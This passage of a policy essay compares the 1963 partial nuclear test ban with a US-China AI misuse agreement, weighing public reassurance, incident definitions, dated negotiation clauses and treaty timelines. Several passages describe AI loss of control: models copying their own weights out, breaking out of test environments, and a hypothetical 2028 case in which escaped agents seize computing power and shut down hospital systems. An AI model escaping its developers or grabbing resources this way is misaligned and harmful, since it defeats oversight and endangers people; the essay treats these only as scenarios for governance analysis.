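Khrushchev had already offered a way around the problem on 2 July, when he accepted a ban that left out underground tests. He had rejected that idea when Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed it in 1961. According to the IAEA, 34 US senators had urged a partial ban in May. The Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, observed that such a ban would make on-site inspection unnecessary. The negotiators finished in ten days because they no longer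 had to settle the question of inspection, which had blocked them for almost five years.

### What Kennedy promised to win the Senate

Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and he could not expect that if the Joint Chiefs testified against it. The Office of the Historian's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* sets out their conditions, which they called safeguards. The United States would run a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories modern enough to retain good scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests at short notice, and get better at detecting violations.

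On 10 September Kennedy gave the Senate's two party leaders a written assurance that included the safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes the assurance as instrumental in winning over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader. Two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The Joint Chiefs' most serious reservation was that the treaty might create "a euphoria in the West" that would weaken the public's willingness to pay for defence. Opponents of disarmament thus expected the same relaxation that worries supporters of AI limits today, and they obtained concrete promises about tests and laboratories to guard against it. Supporters of a complete ban got only a line in the treaty's preamble about continuing negotiations towards an end to all tests.

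### Tests before and after the treaty

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists tests by year. The United States carried out 183 tests in the five years before 1963 and 229 in the five years after. This comparison exaggerates the increase because neither superpower tested for almost three years of the earlier period. Yearly averages over shorter periods are a fairer comparison.

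| Period | American tests a year | Soviet tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1958, before the pause | 36 | 16 |
| 1959–1960, during the pause | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–1962, after the pause collapsed | 53 | 69 |
| 1964–1968, after the treaty | 46 | 15 |

Soviet nuclear testing fell far below its 1962 peak, but only to about its 1950s level, while American testing settled above its earlier level. Governments have carried out 2,056 nuclear tests, 1,456 of them after 1963.

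The underground tests were also militarily useful. In 1971 a Pentagon official credited them with much of the effectiveness of two new multiple-warhead missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III.

### The fading of the protest movement

Kennedy had described the treaty honestly, telling Americans in a televised address on 26 July that it was a first step and would not end war or the arms race. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) concludes that the treaty still "tempered public pressure" for a complete ban, because it removed the most visible and offensive part of the arms race.

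Boyer gives the fullest account of the movement's decline. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent by 1965. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, disbanded in spring 1964 when only 25 turned up.

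He suggests five causes:

- The treaties of the period gave an appearance of progress.
- Nuclear weapons became less immediate once tests moved underground, where television could not show them.
- Officials publicised the benefits of nuclear power, which distracted people from the bomb.
- Nuclear strategy became a specialist subject, and the theory of deterrence suggested that the arms race would end in a stable balance.
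- The Vietnam War and the New Left, the student radicalism of the 1960s, took over the energy of the peace movement.

The test ban contributed directly to the first two. The dates also suggest that Vietnam was not the whole explanation. In January 1964, more than a year before the United States greatly escalated the war, Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that Americans had lost their acute concern. He listed the treaty alongside the easing of the conflict over Cuba and better relations with Moscow. But a student group in Wisconsin had already dropped the nuclear issue for Vietnam in the autumn of 1963.

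Other evidence also limits how much of the decline the treaty can explain. The two polls were six years apart, so they don't show when opinion changed. SANE had been weak since 1960, when it excluded communists after a senator's accusations and several of its directors resigned. Outside the United States, protest did not collapse at once. The Easter marches grew from about 200,000 people in 13 countries in 1962 to half a million in 20 countries by 1964. Americans also had some reason to relax, because war had become less likely even as arsenals grew.

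The treaty probably sped up the American movement's decline, but it was not the only cause. The movement stayed quiet for about fifteen years. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* dates the revival to the late 1970s, when nuclear power plants renewed fears of radiation, the end of the Vietnam War freed campaigners to return to disarmament, and relations with Moscow worsened.

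### What the treaty achieved

The treaty did what the public had most wanted, since the three signatories never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China, which refused to sign, tested there until 1974 and 1980. Burr and Montford cite a US government study that tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 American deaths, so ending such tests early probably saved many lives. A misuse agreement that prevented one major attack could be worth having for the same reason, even if it weakened the campaign for limits on loss of control.

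Further agreements followed slowly. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve that treaty until 1990, after the two governments had strengthened its rules for verifying compliance. In 1988 Mexico, Indonesia and four other countries proposed amending the 1963 treaty to cover all tests, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, but the United States opposed the amendment.

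Negotiators completed a ban on all tests in 1996, 33 years after the partial one. It has not entered into force because nine of the countries that must ratify it have not done so. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The major powers had nevertheless stopped testing by 1996, through moratoriums that began as the Cold War ended, and only North Korea has tested since 1998.

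The partial test ban probably did not displace a complete one in 1963, because Khrushchev would not admit any inspectors and the Joint Chiefs opposed a complete ban without inspections. The treaty may have done more harm in the following years, when detection improved but few people were pressing for a complete ban. By then the weapons laboratories also had a presidential promise of aggressive testing. A similar promise attached to a misuse agreement, such as one to protect AI companies from regulation, could do more harm than any change in public mood.

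A repeat is less likely with AI. Underground tests rarely made news, and people far from the site didn't notice them. Companies also train AI models out of public view, but it is hard to keep an incident quiet when a model breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company. Each such incident would remind people that a misuse agreement does not cover all the risks.

### Claims after the summits of 2026

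Officials described their AI agreements in ambitious terms in 2026, but the texts gave the public little way to judge them. In May, Bessent praised a protocol that the two governments had not yet concluded. In the Berkman Klein Center's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*, Mark Esposito thought the Beijing meeting showed that both countries wanted to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, but he was less sure that it would lead to verifiable treaties.

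Some public demands before the September summit were about loss of control itself. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Tech insiders are building bunkers* asked Trump and Xi for a strong agreement to end the reckless competition that could lead to it. Ten days before the meeting, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said AI was at the top of the agenda because of fears of catastrophe for humanity. The two leaders responded with a dialogue and the incident channel, and the American text called the subject "super intelligence".

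This resembles the first two steps of the reassurance argument. Fear of catastrophe had put AI on the agenda, and the American name was misleading. But analysts were not misled. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult. In *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0*, Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026) saw progress in cooperation but few concrete results overall.

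After Shenzhen, Bessent counted the understanding on human involvement in military decisions among the major achievements of Trump's trip. None of these officials appears to have said that the governments had dealt with loss of control. Trump also openly rejected regulation, and people are unlikely to believe that a government has AI under control when its president says he does not want to slow it down.

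### Whether public pressure fell

Pressure grew after the May summit. The AI company employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In September, around the time Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a senior safety researcher at the company put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10 percent. According to ABC News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown that month, and OpenAI's Sam Altman scaled back his company's development. The incidents and warnings had more influence than anything Bessent had announced in Beijing, but this is a weak test of whether a misuse agreement reassures people, because the governments had not concluded the protocol.

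For the September summit, the evidence is thinner. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) came out on 8 October, two weeks after the leaders met, but its interviews took place in September, so many of them may predate the summit. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, give the main results:

- 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right, and 8 percent thought it too slow.
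- About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.
- Slightly fewer than half gave that importance to competing with China.
- 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

In a Quinnipiac poll, also from September, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, Our World in Data reported. Neither poll repeated a question it had asked before the summit, so they show that concern was high but not whether it had changed. The AI Policy Institute's June poll used different wording, so comparing it with the September polls can't show a change either. A fair test would ask the same question before and after an agreement, and also ask people what they think the agreement covers.

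Campaigning continued into October. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) carried a photograph of a small group calling for restrictions on AI outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. Data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. None of this suggests that the summit calmed people, but it may be too early to tell. Rabinowitch noticed the change in American opinion about five months after the test ban was signed, which for the September summit would be late February 2027.

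A misuse agreement would also leave much of the public's concern unresolved. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. The test ban movement had a single grievance, fallout, that one treaty could remove, while people who want AI to slow down have several. This makes public pressure harder to relieve, but also harder to direct at a limit on loss of control.

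Public pressure has had little effect on Washington so far. Trump opposed a slowdown even though most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Few Americans think either party would handle AI better, so neither party would obviously gain by adopting limits. If leaders are ignoring public opinion, a fall in concern would change little for now. It would matter more after a severe incident or a change of president, when a government might be ready to act but would need public support.

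A misuse agreement that omits pacing could also lead AI companies and researchers to conclude that governments are not interested in slowing development, even while it persuades the public that governments are doing enough. The Center for American Progress noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had begun a formal pause when they responded to the letter. It argued that key groups might not work on ways of slowing development until Washington or Beijing treated the idea as at least a possibility, and it hoped the September talks would send that signal. The published results did not mention pacing.

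### When misuse becomes a reason to race

Concern about misuse can also strengthen the case for faster development. After Shenzhen, for example, Bessent said that an American lead is the best defence against Chinese models (AsiaOne). On this view, a limit on frontier development would help criminals, so a government that takes misuse seriously should reject one.

The argument has some force, because a company with a more capable model can find and repair flaws in its software before attackers with weaker models exploit them. But it supports staying ahead, not any particular speed. If both countries slowed in proportion, the United States would keep its lead and defenders would have more time to make repairs. A fixed compute cap is harder to reconcile with the argument, because Chinese developers could catch up until both sides reached the cap. Attackers would then have models as capable as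 the defenders', although those models would improve more slowly from then on.

A working misuse agreement could weaken Bessent's argument. If Beijing kept the most dangerous Chinese models from attackers, the United States would need a smaller lead to protect itself, and a limit would look less risky. In 2026, Washington used the danger of misuse to justify its lead but had no agreement that reduced that danger.

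Company leaders face the same pressure. When he announced the slowdown, Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually move ahead and create a serious security risk. Altman wrote that no amount of competition facing American companies could justify recklessness. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race with China has already crowded out useful policy and damaged international cooperation. That story appears to persuade officials more than the public, since in the AP-NORC poll far more Americans gave high importance to keeping AI under human control than to competing with China.

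## Clauses and timing that decide whether an agreement is extended

Governments could write a misuse agreement that makes later talks on loss of control easier to start, or one that leaves no opening for them. Much depends on a few clauses, each of which involves a trade-off for the negotiators.

### Defining an incident by its effects

An agreement can define an incident by who caused it, such as a terrorist group that used AI, or by what happened, such as an AI system breaking into a power grid. The second definition covers an intrusion that nobody ordered, and it is easier to apply in the first hours, when officials can see the damage but don't yet know who is responsible.

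Finke cites the AI Risk Repository, a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A definition limited to attackers would leave out the other 159, or 43 percent. Most of those were probably ordinary errors with little bearing on loss of control, but an office that handled the serious ones could notice the rare case that did matter for it.

The incident channel seems to define incidents by their effects, since American officials have not said that an incident must involve an attacker. However, neither government has published a definition.

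The drawback is that governments would have to report their own companies' failures as well as other people's crimes. They would probably insist on a high threshold of harm, which would exclude near misses. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, handles this better. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights by hackers and a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

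The Center for American Progress suggests a different compromise, in which the governments would start with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" and widen it over time. Such a threat would require steps to slow frontier development. Beijing could hardly object to discussing the phrase, since its own broadcaster had used it. Starting with a narrow definition would also avoid an early dispute over loss of control, a term that has many meanings in China, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom the Center cites.

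The definition may never widen, because the government that prefers the narrow version can refuse to change it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a built-in procedure that lets members change the lists of controlled chemicals without ratifying a new treaty, but they did not do so until 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents. That was 22 years after the convention took effect and 20 months after an attack with one of these agents in Salisbury, England.

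A narrow first definition is also easier to widen if it is limited by severity rather than by cause. Governments can widen a definition that covers only very severe incidents, whatever their cause, by lowering the threshold, but widening one that covers only attacks by people means adding loss of control, the step they find hardest.

### A dated promise to negotiate

Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention committed its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons but set no deadline, and the chemical treaty took 21 years. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, in work reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, recommend that a broad first treaty on AI list the protocols to be negotiated later and set a timeline for each. A misuse agreement could do the same by requiring talks on loss of control to begin within, say, six months.

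A set date for reopening talks forces each government to choose a delegation and prepare a position, and it makes a failure to meet visible, but it doesn't force anyone to agree. The World Trade Organization's farm agreement required members to reopen talks around the end of 1999, and they did so in March 2000. Those talks became part of the Doha Round, a wider trade negotiation that members began in 2001 and never completed.

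The US-China dialogue already has a weak form of this clause. Its next session was due in November, but no separate session appears to have taken place, and neither government has faced visible consequences. A date would matter more if the text also named the meeting's subject and who had to attend. The Center for American Progress wanted a regular working group on pacing frontier development, with officials, scientists, companies and safety groups from both countries, and an announced date for its next meeting.

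### Expiry dates and reviews

Finke surveyed the rules for ending eight sets of international agreements. None of the rules set conditions for ending a treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt with states that wanted to leave early. The treaties differed mainly in whether they had a time limit.

| Treaty | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until a member gave two years' notice | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
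| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a conference on extending it | Members made it permanent in 1995 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | No member has withdrawn |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | Extended in 2021, expired in 2026 |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence that a time limit can help extend an agreement. The nuclear powers wanted the treaty to be permanent, and in 1995 they needed the votes of countries that had been waiting for them to disarm. In return, those countries got a stronger review process and a promise to complete a ban on all nuclear tests by the end of 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, although talks on the test ban had begun in 1994 and might have succeeded anyway. Once the treaty was permanent, the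 countries without nuclear weapons could no longer use its expiry to bargain, and they gained much less at later review conferences.

An expiry date would give less leverage in a misuse agreement, because both governments would want to keep their protection against terrorists and each would know that the other was likely to renew. The agreement could also lapse because of an unrelated quarrel, as could easily happen between Washington and Beijing, and attackers would benefit.

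Finke finds different problems with expiry dates for another kind of agreement, a compute cap. An expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed. Developers who expected the cap to lapse could prepare to train larger models as soon as it did. Companies would also have a fixed date at which to lobby governments.

Finke recommends a cap that lasts five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties cannot agree, they can extend the cap for two years or let it end. This reverses the order of the ozone treaties, in which governments agreed to do research first and accepted cuts later.

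For a misuse agreement, a compulsory review is probably safer than an expiry date, because the agreement stays in force if the review fails. But a review puts less pressure on a government that is content with things as they are.

### Capability levels that reopen the talks

Governments could also agree to start new talks when AI reaches a certain capability. For example, the agreement might require a meeting within 30 days if any model can independently carry out a research project on improving AI.

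The advantage of such a trigger is that governments can accept it even if they disagree about the future. A government that thinks loss of control is science fiction expects the trigger never to apply, so it seems to give up nothing by accepting, while one that takes the danger seriously expects talks within a few years.

It is hard to know when a model has reached the level. Scholefield and colleagues discuss Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions very well but give little help to a novice trying to make a weapon. A government that didn't want talks could use this gap between test scores and actual danger to dispute any result. Righetti suggests first identifying the evidence that would convince policymakers, such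 as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with the model's help, and then designing tests to produce it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* addresses the related question of when a model has become too dangerous to spread, and lists possible thresholds. One is a model that makes AI research five times faster. Another is a model whose open release would leave the world unable to halt AI development. The paper notes that other countries must be able to monitor any such threshold, and that one set too late is useless.

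It may already be late to set some of these triggers. The Center for American Progress reports that one leading company has described the automation of AI development as already underway. If negotiators set a trigger too low, it would apply on the day they signed, so a government that wanted to avoid talks would refuse to sign. If they set it too high, a company might pass it before anyone outside knew.

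A computation threshold is easier to measure but goes out of date as algorithms improve. Scholefield and colleagues cite proposals to review thresholds every year, as well as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's proposal to review them as often as every couple of months.

### Saying what the agreement leaves out

The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, which the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2005, makes it a crime for individuals to possess or use radioactive material in order to kill, injure or cause serious damage. Article 4 excludes the official activities of states' military forces where other international law governs them. The article's last paragraph says that the convention "does not address, nor can it be interpreted as addressing" whether states may legally use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

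Because of that sentence, nobody could plausibly claim that the convention settled the nuclear question. A similar sentence in a misuse agreement might read: "This agreement does not limit the development of AI and does not address AI systems that act outside human control." Journalists could quote it whenever a leader overstated what the agreement did, which would reduce the kind of false reassurance that followed the partial test ban.

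Such a clause can slow negotiations and be read as permission. Russia proposed the nuclear terrorism convention in the late 1990s, and negotiators spent years arguing over the exclusion of military forces, because some governments thought it would excuse the nuclear powers. Negotiators tried to address this concern in Article 4, which also says that the exclusion does not make unlawful acts lawful. In an AI agreement, companies might cite the exclusion as proof that governments had considered limits and rejected them. Negotiators could reduce that risk by putting the dated promise to negotiate in the same article.

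### Keeping later monitoring possible

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours early agreements that leave room for later monitoring. A misuse agreement could unintentionally rule out that monitoring, for instance by promising developers permanent confidentiality in return for information about attackers, or by recognising a right to keep all data centres secret so that terrorists can't find them.

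The least demanding protection is a clause stating that nothing in the agreement prevents the parties from later monitoring data centres or training runs. The paper also suggests early agreements against secret AI projects, such as a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and argues that a secret data centre would be much less likely if the major powers began to track all AI chips now. These measures would help a later loss-of-control limit more than any of the other clauses, because inspectors can't easily reconstruct where chips went years earlier, but they would also be the hardest to justify in an agreement about terrorists.

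### One incident under two agreements

Suppose that the United States and China sign a misuse agreement in January 2027. The short version defines an incident as an attack by a non-state actor using AI, has no end date, and expresses a hope for further dialogue. The long version differs in five ways:

- It covers any serious damage that an AI system does in the other country, whatever the cause.
- It requires talks on loss of control every six months.
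- It requires a special meeting within 30 days of an incident that no person directed.
- It provides for a full review every two years.
- It states that the agreement does not limit AI development or deal with loss of control.

In June 2028, AI agents that an American company is testing internally escape onto the internet. While looking for spare computing power, and without anyone telling them to, they shut down the record systems of 40 Chinese hospitals for three days, and several patients die.

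| Time | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Chinese officials use the channel because they suspect criminals | Chinese officials use the channel because hospitals are down |
| Fourth day, when the company finds that its own agents were responsible | The incident no longer falls under the agreement, so Washington has no duty to explain more | Washington still has to explain what happened |
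| First month | Any talks need a new mandate, while some in Beijing suspect a disguised American attack | The special meeting takes place, with officials who have met three times before |
| Public debate | Leaders can call the accident a gap that nobody foresaw | Critics can point to the sentence that named the gap |
| January 2029 | The agreement continues unchanged | The review has to consider the incident |

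The long version is better at every stage, but the difference is smaller than it looks in the table. After so many deaths, the two presidents would probably speak under either version. Washington might break its promise to explain, because the facts would embarrass an American company. The special meeting could end without any agreement on limits.

The clauses would matter most after a less serious accident, one that damaged a few companies and killed nobody. Leaders could ignore it under the short version, as they mostly ignored the incidents of July 2026, but the long version would require officials to meet and discuss it.

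### Whether extra clauses cost signatures

In response to the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Several of these clauses are meant to make an agreement lead to something larger, so officials who share his view would recognise that purpose and object to them.

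The objection applies much less to some clauses than to others. Washington's own alert proposal seems to define incidents by their effects. Kratsios might even welcome a sentence stating that the agreement does not limit AI development. Regular reviews are common in treaties. The dated promise to negotiate limits is the clause most likely to drive Washington away, followed by the capability trigger.

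An example with invented numbers shows how much a lost signature would matter. Suppose the chance of a later loss-of-control limit is 6 percent with no misuse agreement, 9 percent with the short version and 15 percent with the long one. If the governments are 80 percent likely to sign the short version, proposing it gives an 8.4 percent chance of a limit (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6). Proposing the long version gives a higher chance if the governments are at least 27 percent likely to sign it.

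These figures assume that the stepping-stone view is right. If the substitute view is right and the short version lowers the chance of a limit below 6 percent, the long version is the better proposal however unlikely governments are to sign it, as long as signing it raises that chance. But the calculation leaves out the attacks that a misuse agreement would prevent, so someone who cares mainly about terrorism has good reason to prefer the short version, which governments are more likely to sign.

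A right to withdraw may persuade some reluctant states to sign. For a compute cap, Finke proposes that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. Most treaties require longer notice. Among 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites, about 28 percent had a notice period of four months or less.

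### Covering both risks from the start

Negotiators could avoid having to extend an agreement later by covering misuse and loss of control together. The EU's code of practice does this for companies. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A company follows the same process for each risk, which includes tests, safeguards and a report to the EU's AI Office.

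Many leading Western developers signed the EU's code in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The combination of risks does not seem to have put companies off. But they had little to gain by staying out, because the EU's AI Act requires them to manage serious risks whether or not they sign. No such law backs an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The code also sets no upper limit on what a company may build.

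Scholefield and colleagues propose a similar treaty. Any model above a compute threshold would need audits, and national AI safety institutes could pause its development if the risks were unacceptable. The threshold works the same way whether the danger comes from a terrorist or from the model itself, so negotiators need only one set of rules.

The United States and China were among the 28 countries that, with the EU, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which recognised that serious harm could come from intentional misuse of advanced AI or from unintended problems of control. Governments accepted the combination easily because the declaration required them to do almost nothing. A combined agreement with real obligations would face all the resistance to loss-of-control limits at once, which could delay protection against misuse by years. Governments could reduce the delay by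 including loss of control only in the provisions that demand least of them, such as shared tests and incident reports, and leaving caps for later. This would be close to the long version in the example above.

### How long the second agreement takes

The ozone treaties, which campaigners for an AI treaty often cite, were extended unusually quickly. The table shows the time between each agreement and a fuller one on the same or a closely related subject.

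| First agreement | Fuller agreement | Years between them | When the fuller agreement took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2.5 | 1989 |
| Framework convention on climate change, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 5.5 | 2005 |
| SALT I interim agreement on nuclear missiles, 1972 | SALT II, 1979 | 7 | Never |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 21 | 1997 |
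| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | 33 | Not yet |

The median is seven years. The list is also biased toward the stepping-stone view because it includes only cases in which governments eventually wrote a second agreement, so it leaves out UN Resolution 1540.

SALT I is the only case in the table that combined an expiry date with a promise of further talks. The United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years and agreed to keep negotiating. The freeze expired in 1977 without a replacement, but both sides kept observing the limits and signed SALT II two years later. The clauses may have kept the talks going, but they did not produce a new treaty before the freeze expired.

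Forecasts for the automation of AI research are much shorter than most of these intervals. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible, according to Finke. In the same conversation, Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, which would help build their successors faster. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis gave a 50% chance that AI would have the full range of human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. OpenAI had already set a goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* was less specific in 2025 and expected AI smarter than the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s.

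Company leaders may have an incentive to predict fast progress, and OpenAI's date is only a target, but the comparison is still discouraging for anyone who wants to begin with misuse and move on to limits. If the two governments signed a misuse agreement in January 2027 and moved at the pace of the ozone talks, they would adopt a limit in the middle of 2029, before the end of the decade but more than a year after OpenAI's target. At the pace of the climate talks they would adopt one in 2032, and at the pace of SALT in 2034 or later. If full automation takes until the late 2030s, all three paces would be fast enough.

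Governments can move much faster when they are frightened. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. But a hotline restricts nobody, and to agree on limits, even frightened governments need a text to sign and some way to check compliance.

The usual five-year treaty review cycle, with a first review in 2032, is too slow for a misuse agreement that is supposed to lead to limits. Finke's five-year period causes less trouble because the cap would already be in force while governments worked out when to relax it. Finke also contrasts AI, which improves exponentially, with the ozone layer, which was thinning slowly and steadily. Without a cap, reviews would have to take place every few months to keep up, and they would need the same few specialists who carry out the agreement.
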